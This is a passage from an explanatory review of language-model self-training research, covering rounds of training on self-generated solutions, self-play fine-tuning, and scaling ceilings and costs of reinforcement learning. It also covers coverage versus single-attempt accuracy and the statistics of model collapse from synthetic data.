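As the theory predicts, the weakest models got worse on GSM8K and the strongest got worse on the easy questions. The number of questions per round also had the predicted effect. With 600, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% on GSM8K, and with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. Using 16 attempts per question instead of one added another 2.2 points.

The starting pass rate alone does not determine the gain, however. Qwen2.5-7B started at 18.1% on GSM8K and gained 2 points, while the smallest Llama model started at 18.9% on DeepMind Mathematics and gained 17 points. The constants A and γ must differ a good deal between tasks, and the theory does not predict their values.

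The theory also explains a plateau better than a later fall. Because it holds γ fixed, the guarantee rises every round for a starting point in the favourable range. If training on ever easier mixtures made the model neglect more of the hard questions, γ would grow and the ceiling would drop, but Liu and colleagues do not model that. They suggest the ceiling is one reason developers add other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, after these rounds.

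### When an easy-to-hard order helps

A weak model finds few correct solutions to hard problems, so it may help to start with easy ones. Liu and colleagues compare two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One mixes difficulty levels evenly in every round. The other uses a single level per round, starting with the easiest and moving up.

The theory favours the easy-to-hard order under four conditions.

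- The gaps between levels are moderate. If they are tiny, the order hardly matters, and if they are large, a model trained on one level still fails at the next.
- The size of the gaps stays fairly stable as the model changes.
- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the advantage disappears quickly.
- The model's starting pass rate lies in a suitable range. It must solve enough problems to gain from the first rounds without already being near the ceiling.

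They checked the first and third conditions by training a small Llama model to find the shortest path between two points in a network. The easy-to-hard order did best when the pass rate on the easiest level was roughly 15% to 40% higher, in relative terms, than on the next level. For models starting between 35% and 55%, this order mostly began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

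Qwen3-8B trained on ten kinds of problem from DeepMind Mathematics, each with easy, medium and hard versions. A strict order, with one difficulty level per round, beat an even mixture of the levels on six kinds and did worse on four. A softer order, in which each round favoured one level but included some of the others, gave the best result on nine of the ten.

The largest gain was 17 points, on adding and subtracting several numbers. In that run, about 87% of the first round's questions were easy. The strict order produced the largest loss, 6.6 points, on finding the nearest whole-number root. Most of the other gains were below 5 points. The study left out problem types whose levels differed little in difficulty or where the order changed the result by less than a point, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than in these results.

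Moving from easy to hard problems is consistent with the evidence on narrowing. Easy problems are useful while the model is too weak to solve others, and the schedule removes them before they dominate the data. The loops that narrowed used the same problems in every round, and the mix of training data depended on which ones the model solved.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns from problems the model gets wrong. It needs a reference solution to every problem and uses the model's own answers as examples to avoid. In each round, the previous version of the model answers every problem, and training raises the probability that the new version assigns to the reference solution relative to that answer.

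Let t be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the reference's probability, minus the amount by which it has raised the logarithm of the model's own answer, times a scaling factor. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−t)).

Before training, t is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With a scaling factor of 1, if training doubles the probability of the reference and halves the probability of the model's answer, t rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

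When the model's answers have the same distribution as the references, every pair appears equally often with the two answers swapped. The change that cut the loss to 0.22 for one order raises it to 1.61 for the other, for a total of 1.83, compared with 1.39 if the model is left alone. Any preference between the two answers raises the total loss, so SPIN stops improving once the model matches its reference data, however many rounds follow.

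*Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) adapted the method to writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-language descriptions. It started from a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights that had already trained on human-made examples. Over four rounds, the share of the model's formulas that exactly matched the reference rose from 68.2% to 70.1%, 72.5%, 74.1% and 74.9%. On Sheetpedia, a set of 2,167 examples from real spreadsheets that were not part of training, the share rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds, then stayed flat at 68.9% and 69.2%.

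The slowdown looks like the limit the argument predicts, but the training schedule may have contributed. For the fourth round, Xie cut the learning rate to a fifth and raised the scaling factor fifty-fold, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from approaching the reference data.

Plain SPIN did worse. In a separate comparison, it rose from 68.5% to 71.9%, then fell to 71.1% and 70.6%. Between 15% and 20% of the model's formulas differed from the reference but computed the same result, such as A1+A2+A3 instead of SUM(A1:A3). SPIN penalises all of these as errors, even though the same form may be the reference in another example.

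Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, therefore runs every formula. It gives full weight to formulas that produce a wrong result, at most a quarter of that weight to correct formulas written in a different form, and none to exact matches or formulas that fail to run.

Gains were larger on hard problems, unlike in loops that learn only from successes. The share of formulas with the right result rose by 11 percentage points for those with five or more functions and by 4 to 8 points for simpler ones. A reference is available even when the model never finds the right formula itself, so hard problems stay in the data.

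The references are also imperfect. Xie judged that about 18% of a sample of 500 could be shorter or more idiomatic, and a model trained only to match the references would learn their awkward forms too.

### Gains that don't carry over

A model's score can rise on the kind of problem it trains on while falling on others. InternVL2.5 reached its best score on the training kind, 64.6%, in the last of five ordinary rounds with eight attempts per problem. Its score on MathVerse, another set of visual maths problems, rose from 29.3% to a peak of 33.1% and then fell to about 30%. On a third test, We-Math, it ended 2.2 points below its peak. The runs with 16 attempts per problem showed the same pattern. Comparing the last score with the best of several exaggerates a decline, because the best score is partly luck, but luck should also affect scores on the first test.

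The clearest loss came from a method that uses pairs of solutions to train the model to prefer a correct solution over a wrong one. Each round continues from the previous round's model, whereas ReST-EM starts again from the original. When Zhong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model this way on GSM8K, its GSM8K score stayed between 91% and 92% for three rounds, but its score on the medical questions, which it had not trained on, fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%.

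Their own method, applied to the same kind of pairs, kept the medical score at about 53.5% throughout and raised the GSM8K score slightly. This suggests that the loss came from the choice of solutions rather than from repeated training itself. FormulaSPIN's gains on Sheetpedia also carried over to its second test, although both tests require writing spreadsheet formulas.

Rebalancing does not always protect performance on other kinds of problems. When Qwen2-VL made 16 attempts per problem, repeating its solutions to rarely solved problems raised its score by 4 points on problems like those it trained on but lowered its We-Math score by 1.3 points. A problem the model solved once then appears 16 times with the same solution, which makes the mixture of problems more even but adds no new reasoning about the hard ones. Starting the model partway through successful solutions does produce new reasoning,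 and it improved all three scores in that setting, by 4.6, 1.7 and 1.4 points.

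## Does reinforcement learning on language models run into a ceiling?

Performance levels off in a long reinforcement learning run on a language model, and researchers can sometimes estimate the ceiling well before the run reaches it. The ceiling depends on the training recipe, the model and the problems. Many published runs stop too early to show a ceiling, which is why some researchers fit S-shaped curves to their results and others fit straight lines.

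Like the round-based methods of the previous section, reinforcement learning uses problems with a verifier. But it also learns from wrong answers, and it updates the model after every batch of problems, often thousands of times in a run. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25.

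If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, so it learns little through reinforcement learning from problems it almost never solves.

### An S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the pass rate grows with compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on math problems with known answers. They held back 1,000 problems from the same collection and, after every 100 updates, measured the average pass rate over 16 attempts at each. The results fit this formula:

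pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent so far and R0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

gain already made / gain still to come = (C / Cmid)^B.

With B = 1, each doubling of compute doubles this ratio, from 1:1 at the midpoint to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. The table shows the share of the total gain made at each point. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe had a B of about 2.

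| Compute | Share of total gain, B = 1 | Share of total gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × Cmid | 67% | 80% |
| 4 × Cmid | 80% | 94% |
| 8 × Cmid | 89% | 98% |

With B = 1, training from four to eight times the midpoint takes as much compute as all the training before it and adds only 9% of the total gain.

To test the formula's predictions, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The second half followed the curve closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

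These tests are good evidence that a stable run is predictable, but they extend the curve only two or three times beyond the data. The held-out problems also came from the training collection, so the formula predicts performance on problems of the same kind. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, also followed a consistent trend, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how far the gains generalise.

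### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling in this formula, A, is specific to one training recipe, and small technical choices can shift it. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision.

One group of processors writes the solutions while another updates the model. The two groups run different software and compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Training uses the ratio of these probabilities to correct for changes in the model since it wrote the solution, so small rounding errors can push the updates in the wrong direction.

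How much the precision fix matters depends on the rest of the recipe. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices, removing the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, though it still hurt Scout. Several other choices raised the ceiling when added to the basic recipe, but removing any one of them from the full recipe mostly changed how fast the model learned. This may be partly because the tests on the basic recipe were shorter. They generally ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 16,000 for tests on the full recipe, and in a short run it is hard to tell a low ceiling from slow progress.

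Three other changes raised the ceiling. Dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time helped, which fits evidence from round-based training that easy problems crowd out hard ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher final level. Larger batches had the same effect. With small batches, the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled.

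Model size mattered too. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence of what a larger model or a better recipe would reach. Some methods that did best with little compute had lower ceilings than other methods, so early results can also overstate a method's potential.

### Why others see a straight line

Two reports from 2026, each a company's account of its own product, describe steady gains instead of a plateau. In *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta reported that its model's pass rate on training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes the same pattern in mathematics and programming over many thousands of steps.

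A straight line of this kind means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. A pass rate can't rise like this forever, but the line can be the middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic axis, the slope of Khatri's curve is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the share of the total gain already made. That product is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.21 when f is 0.3 or 0.7. With B = 1, a run needs more than five times the compute to get from 30% to 70% of its gain, and the slope stays within a sixth of its maximum over that range. Ordinary measurement noise can easily hide a bend that small.

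Extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% and approaches a ceiling of 80%, with B = 1. The table compares the true pass rate with a straight line that matches the curve's height and slope at the midpoint.

| Compute | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × Cmid | 60% | 60% |
| 4 × Cmid | 68% | 71% |
| 8 × Cmid | 73% | 81% |
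| 16 × Cmid | 76% | 92% |
| 32 × Cmid | 78% | 102% |

The two forecasts are practically the same after one doubling and differ by 3 points after two. After five doublings, the line predicts an impossible score.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms, the straight line and the S-curve, on real runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba, once on math problems alone and once on a mixture of math and programming. Both forms fitted the first 200 steps of each run almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

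The fits by Cheng and colleagues also show that a short run is weak evidence about a ceiling. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the S-curve's ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. For the math-only run on the same test, the fit put the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours and the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the fitted ceiling, A, as a long-run limit. Khatri and colleagues' ceilings are more reliable because they rest on much longer runs and a less noisy measure.

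### How pretraining changes the returns

A language model learns from text during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining affects reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They built small language models that read and write only chess moves, because commercial models are too expensive for such experiments.

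The models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights. They learned first from human games on the website Lichess, then from worked examples that listed possible continuations before choosing one. Reinforcement learning followed, on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a local straight-line law described the results:

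pass rate = level + slope × (log10 of reinforcement learning compute − 20).

The level is the pass rate at 10^20 operations of reinforcement learning. Models that were better at predicting human moves reached higher levels, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The slope rose with the amount of pretraining data. More pretraining therefore gave a model a better start and a larger gain from each later tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

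Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs ended before the S-curve flattened. Only the runs of a 20-million-weight model were long enough to fit the full S-curve, and in those runs the pretraining error also predicted the estimated ceiling.

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed as the total budget grew. For the 20-million-weight model, the share used for reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, starting reinforcement learning early did not make up for a weaker pretrained model. With a larger budget, further pretraining brought smaller returns, so more of the compute was better used for reinforcement learning.

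Chess puzzles have one right move at each step and a tiny vocabulary, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary language models. But Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text. Among versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, those with more pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. That test covered only one model size.

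### New reasoning, or old reasoning more often?

A higher pass rate after training could mean that the model has learned new methods for solving problems, or that it more often uses methods it already had. Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, seems to offer a way to tell. If the original model, given enough attempts, solves as many problems as the trained one, training may only have made its existing successes more frequent.

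In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts per problem, but that the original models matched or overtook them when given many. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in their ProRL paper that long training widened the range of problems a model could solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mixture of reasoning tasks.

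Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base with one attempt and with 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after training on math problems. AIME is the school contest, CodeContests is a programming test, and BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1024, before | Pass@1024, after |
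|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The pass rate for a single attempt rose on every test, while coverage fell on two, barely changed on one and rose on two. The two AIME results are weak evidence because each contest has only 30 problems. Coverage fell from 27 problems to 25 on one and rose from 23 to 25 on the other. Three of the four problems gained or lost depended on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

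The losses in programming are more convincing. A second version of the model, trained on math and programming together, solved 12 CodeContests problems the original never solved, but failed on 22 the original could solve. One of the 22 was to sum all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow. Even so, the model's average pass rate on the test rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, mostly because it became more reliable on problems the original could already solve.

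After training on math problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT went from 0 to 749 correct plans in 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet task. The skill may not be new, because 0 successes in 1,024 attempts shows only that the original success rate was probably below 0.3%. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would usually fail all 1,024.

Coverage is very sensitive to such rare successes. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, that chance hardly changes, because it was already almost 100%. Coverage can therefore increase substantially without the model learning any new method of reasoning.

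Cheng and colleagues model this mathematically, with a language model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it tries algebra 60% of the time, checking cases 30% and geometry 10%. If the training problems reward algebra and geometry equally but never reward case-checking, training in the long run eliminates case-checking and leaves algebra at about 86% and geometry at about 14%, the same ratio as before. The language model then becomes slightly better at new problems that only geometry can solve, but it can no longer solve those that require case-checking.

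The same mechanism could explain gains and losses outside mathematics. The math-only run raised the Qwen model's score on a planning test from 54.3% to 66.1% but lowered its score on a test of software tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one failed example, the model made the correct request to a tool, then generated fake replies from the tool and repeated the request.

To look for changes in strategy directly, Cheng and colleagues had another language model sort 16 solutions per question, from before and after training, by their main method. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that was not among the original model's 16 solutions. These methods may not be new, since 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a method that the original model used 5% of the time.

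In chess, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. The share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, although their success rate on a single attempt kept rising.

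Meta cites the rise in both Pass@1 and Pass@16 on training problems as evidence that Muse Spark kept its variety. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish this, because the Qwen model's Pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 51.4% to 67.2% while its Pass@1024 fell.

The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. It doesn't rule out that training also produces new ones, because no finite number of samples can prove that the model lacked a strategy before training. In practice, it may not matter much whether a model lacks a strategy or uses it once in a million attempts.

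### What the next gain costs

Reinforcement learning could become too expensive to scale up long before it reaches a ceiling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer a question, takes 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on the AIME contest against compute, and each seems to cover a hundredfold range, although OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%.

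Ord reads the second line as half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

factor in reinforcement learning = (factor in inference)².

By this rule, 100 times more inference corresponds to 100² = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and three times more inference corresponds to about ten times more reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the percentages in the charts give a factor of about 4,000 for the rise from 20% to 80%, so 10,000 is a round figure. In a later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning took the score from about 26% to 88%, which supports the 10,000 figure. The Oxford University repository lists Ord's preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), as not peer reviewed.

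Ord's charts imply that reinforcement learning adds about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the fits of Cheng and colleagues provide a rough check on that slope. On AIME 2024, the much smaller Qwen model gained about 13 points per tenfold increase when trained on math problems alone and about 22 when programming was added. On AIME 2025, it gained about 9 and 11, respectively. These slopes are similar in size to Ord's, but they varied a great deal with the test and the training problems.

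Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning gets from its compute. Pretraining corrects the model on every token of text, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

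Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total training cost at first because it started from a tiny base. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3, so the tenfold increase raised the total by only about 9%. Khatri and colleagues cite a similarly small share for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning came to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two stages were already equal for its Grok 4 model.

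Ord concluded that reinforcement learning might bring one more jump after GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, before cheap scaling ended. He also estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is less secure because it assumes that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth a thousandfold increase in inference. Ord cites Jones's work on Hex as one source for that rate, but Jones found a fifteenfold saving in search for each tenfold increase in training, which makes a hundredfold increase worth only about 225 times more inference. Using Jones's rate would lower the estimate from a million to about 50,000. Either increase would be very expensive for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

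Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepted much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. It disputed the 10,000 estimate because that figure rests on a few points read from charts without numbers, and because better methods can change the slope. For example, performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' final recipe as with plain GRPO, though their experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 did.

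Epoch AI also disputed that long answers will remain expensive, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

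Falling token prices make it cheaper to match last year's performance, but they don't show that ten times more reinforcement learning would produce a larger improvement at the frontier.

Results from later models support parts of both arguments. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty for long reasoning. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to score higher. The middle stage shows that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more efficient, as Epoch AI argued. The last stage fits Ord's view that further gains come with longer answers.

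The straight lines from Meta and Microsoft AI show that reinforcement learning kept improving models over long runs. Ord's account also predicts these lines, since a fixed gain for each tenfold increase in compute means that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. We can't use them to test his ratio, because Meta measured compute in steps, and the compute per step isn't fixed. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, each step took more GPU-hours as the model's answers grew longer.

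AIME itself, the contest behind Ord's estimate, has little room left to show a slowdown, since MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 problems.

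## What happens when a model trains on its own output without any check?

The training loops in the last two sections discarded wrong answers or trained the model away from them. Without such a check, a model that trains on its own output risks model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety over successive generations. Whether it collapses depends mostly on what happens to the real data, and an example with a single unknown number shows why.

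### Copying a bell curve

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the centre of a bell curve, such as the average height in a population, and already knows the curve's spread. She averages 100 real measurements. The expected squared error of her estimate is the variance (the average squared distance from the centre) divided by the number of measurements, or 1% of the variance.

Now she draws 100 artificial measurements from a bell curve centred on her estimate, throws the real ones away, and averages the artificial ones. The new average misses the old estimate by a fresh random amount, which also has an expected square of 0.01. The fresh error is independent of the earlier one, so the expected squares add up to 0.02. After G generations,

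squared error = G × 0.01 × variance,

which comes to 0.20 of the variance after 20 generations. The estimate is then typically off by about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 at the start.

If she keeps all the data instead, the average of the old batches is exactly her previous estimate, and the new batch is centred on that estimate too. The new batch makes up only 1/G of the pool in generation G, so its random error moves the pooled average by only 1/G as much and adds 0.01/G² to the squared error. The total is

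0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...),

which never exceeds 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0165.

| Generation | Replace the data each time | Keep all the data | Same amount of data as in the "keep all" column, but all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.0146 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 0.2000 | 0.0160 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.0163 | 0.0001 |

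Keeping the data stops the error from growing much but doesn't reduce the error. The artificial measurements add no information about the population beyond the original 100, so 10,000 mostly artificial measurements give a worse estimate than the original 100 alone. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) proved that the same two formulas hold for a wide family of statistical models when each generation has plenty of data.

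These are averages over many repetitions. In a single run, the second generation's estimate has a 35% chance of being closer to the truth than the first's. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculated such probabilities for longer chains in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. They also showed that replacing the data does no lasting harm if batch size grows faster than linearly with the generation number. It must grow faster still if the estimation method is biased. If the batches double in size each generation, the error never exceeds 0.02, but the 20th generation needs more than 52 million artificial measurements.

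### How variety disappears

The statistician knew the spread of the curve. If she has to estimate that too, and replaces the data each time, the spread shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually below 1. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one of each multiplies the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

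With 100 measurements per generation, the typical variance falls by about 18% over 20 generations and to less than a ten-thousandth of its true value over 1,000. Xu and colleagues proved that it eventually falls below any positive level. The expected squared error of the variance still grows without limit, because a few rare runs produce enormous variances. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the variance also collapses when the centre must be estimated too.

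Rare facts disappear much sooner. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and generates a data set of the same size to train the next model. A fact that appeared once in the original data will appear once on average in the new data, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case no later generation can recover it. After five generations, about 73% of the facts that originally appeared once are gone, compared with 4% of those that appeared ten times. If the original data stay in the training pool, no fact drops out, and each fact's share of the pool stays the same on average, though it varies by chance.

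Rare cases can disappear because of generation settings as well as chance. Developers often generate text at a low "temperature", which makes a language model favour its most likely words more strongly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) lists this among the things that remove rare cases early. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, turning 9:1 into 81:1. If the next model learns these odds exactly and also generates at 0.5, they become 6,561:1. The rarer answer falls from 10% to 1.2% and then to 0.015%, however much data each generation produces.

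### The first strong results

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues coined the term model collapse in a 2023 preprint and published the work in *Nature* in 2024. They proved that when each new bell curve is fitted only to samples from the previous one, the error grows without limit. They also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text the previous one had generated.

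*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of this literature, summarises the preprint's language-model results. Perplexity, the main measure, is higher when a model predicts real text less well. It rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. Later models also began to produce text that the first model would never have produced.

In one experiment, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, a program that generates photographs of faces, and added each generation's pictures to the training set. They measured quality by a standard distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

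Both experiments showed clear damage, but neither curve kept getting worse, so they don't show the unlimited growth of error that the proof about bell curves does.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then compared replacing earlier training data with keeping it. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, they proved that if all earlier data stay in the pool, a model's error beyond the unavoidable minimum never exceeds π²/6 times the first model's, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

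Dey and Donoho extended the result to other models and tested it on real data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using features from four existing networks. The error still rose over the generations when they kept all the data, but more slowly than when they replaced it.

### When keeping the real data is not enough

The first generation's mistakes stay in the training pool, and some methods make a small mistake permanent. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a common step in statistics, in which a program ranks thousands of variables by how well each predicts an outcome and keeps only the top-ranked ones before fitting a model.

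Suppose a program can keep only one of two variables, and real data give A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.4. If nine later batches with model-generated outcomes give A 0.3 and B 0.4, the pooled scores are 0.32 and 0.40. Adding more data in the same proportions makes the program more certain to discard A, and later models can't use a variable that the program has discarded. Keeping all the data therefore helps only if the pooled scores still rank the right variables first.

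In an experiment by Zhang and Chen, a model in each generation labelled the data for the next. The data set had 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements. With all three gene-ranking methods they tried, the selected genes drifted away from those selected using the real labels. Prediction errors grew even when the final model trained on real labels.

According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a form of "strong model collapse", in which adding more data can stop improving a model when as little as 0.1% of the training data is artificial.

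The bell curve shows one way this can happen. Suppose 0.1% of the measurements come from a curve whose centre is off by one standard deviation. The average is then off by 0.001 standard deviations, however many measurements there are. With 100 measurements, the random error is 0.1, too large for anyone to notice the shift. With a million, the random error is also 0.001, and beyond that more data barely helps. A small share of artificial data can therefore be harmless in a small experiment but matter in a very large one.

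This example assumes that the artificial data always have the same flaw. If new real data keep arriving and the model that generates the artificial data also learns from them, the flaw shrinks. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for bell curves. All data stay in the pool, and each new batch mixes real and artificial samples without labels to tell them apart. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimate to the truth. A falling share can also be enough if it falls slowly. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks as 1/log(round number) works, but one that shrinks as 1/(round number) does not, even though the total amount of real data still grows without limit.

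Eventually can be a very long time. If more than half of each new batch is real, the squared error halves each time the number of rounds doubles, as it would with purely real data. Below half, working through their update rule gives

squared error ∝ rounds^(−2 × real share).

With 10% real data, halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by 32, and with 1% the factor is about 10^15. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting generated data is still worthwhile, even though collapse in the strict sense never happens.

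### Diffusion models with a share of fresh data

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies a loop in which each generation trains on a fraction α of fresh real samples and a fraction 1 − α of samples from the previous model, with no older data. As long as each generation adds only a small error, an error made m generations ago counts (1 − α)^(2m) times as much as a new one.

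The table applies this formula to the three shares they tested. The last column assumes that every generation makes an equally large new error.

| Fresh real data | Weight of an error after 5 generations | Long-run total, in units of one generation's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | practically 0 | 1.0 |

The theory determines these totals only up to constant factors. Unlike in Turgeman and Tirer's set-up, the error settles above zero because the loop discards old real data.

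Khelifa and colleagues ran the loop for 20 generations on artificial data made of several ten-dimensional bell curves. With 10% fresh data, the samples spread out more and more. With 50%, they spread somewhat but kept their structure, and with 90% they stayed stable. The researchers saw similar behaviour with small images of clothing. They caution that the number of samples needed to learn accurately enough for the theory to apply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, though images probably need fewer than their pixel count suggests.

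### Several models at once

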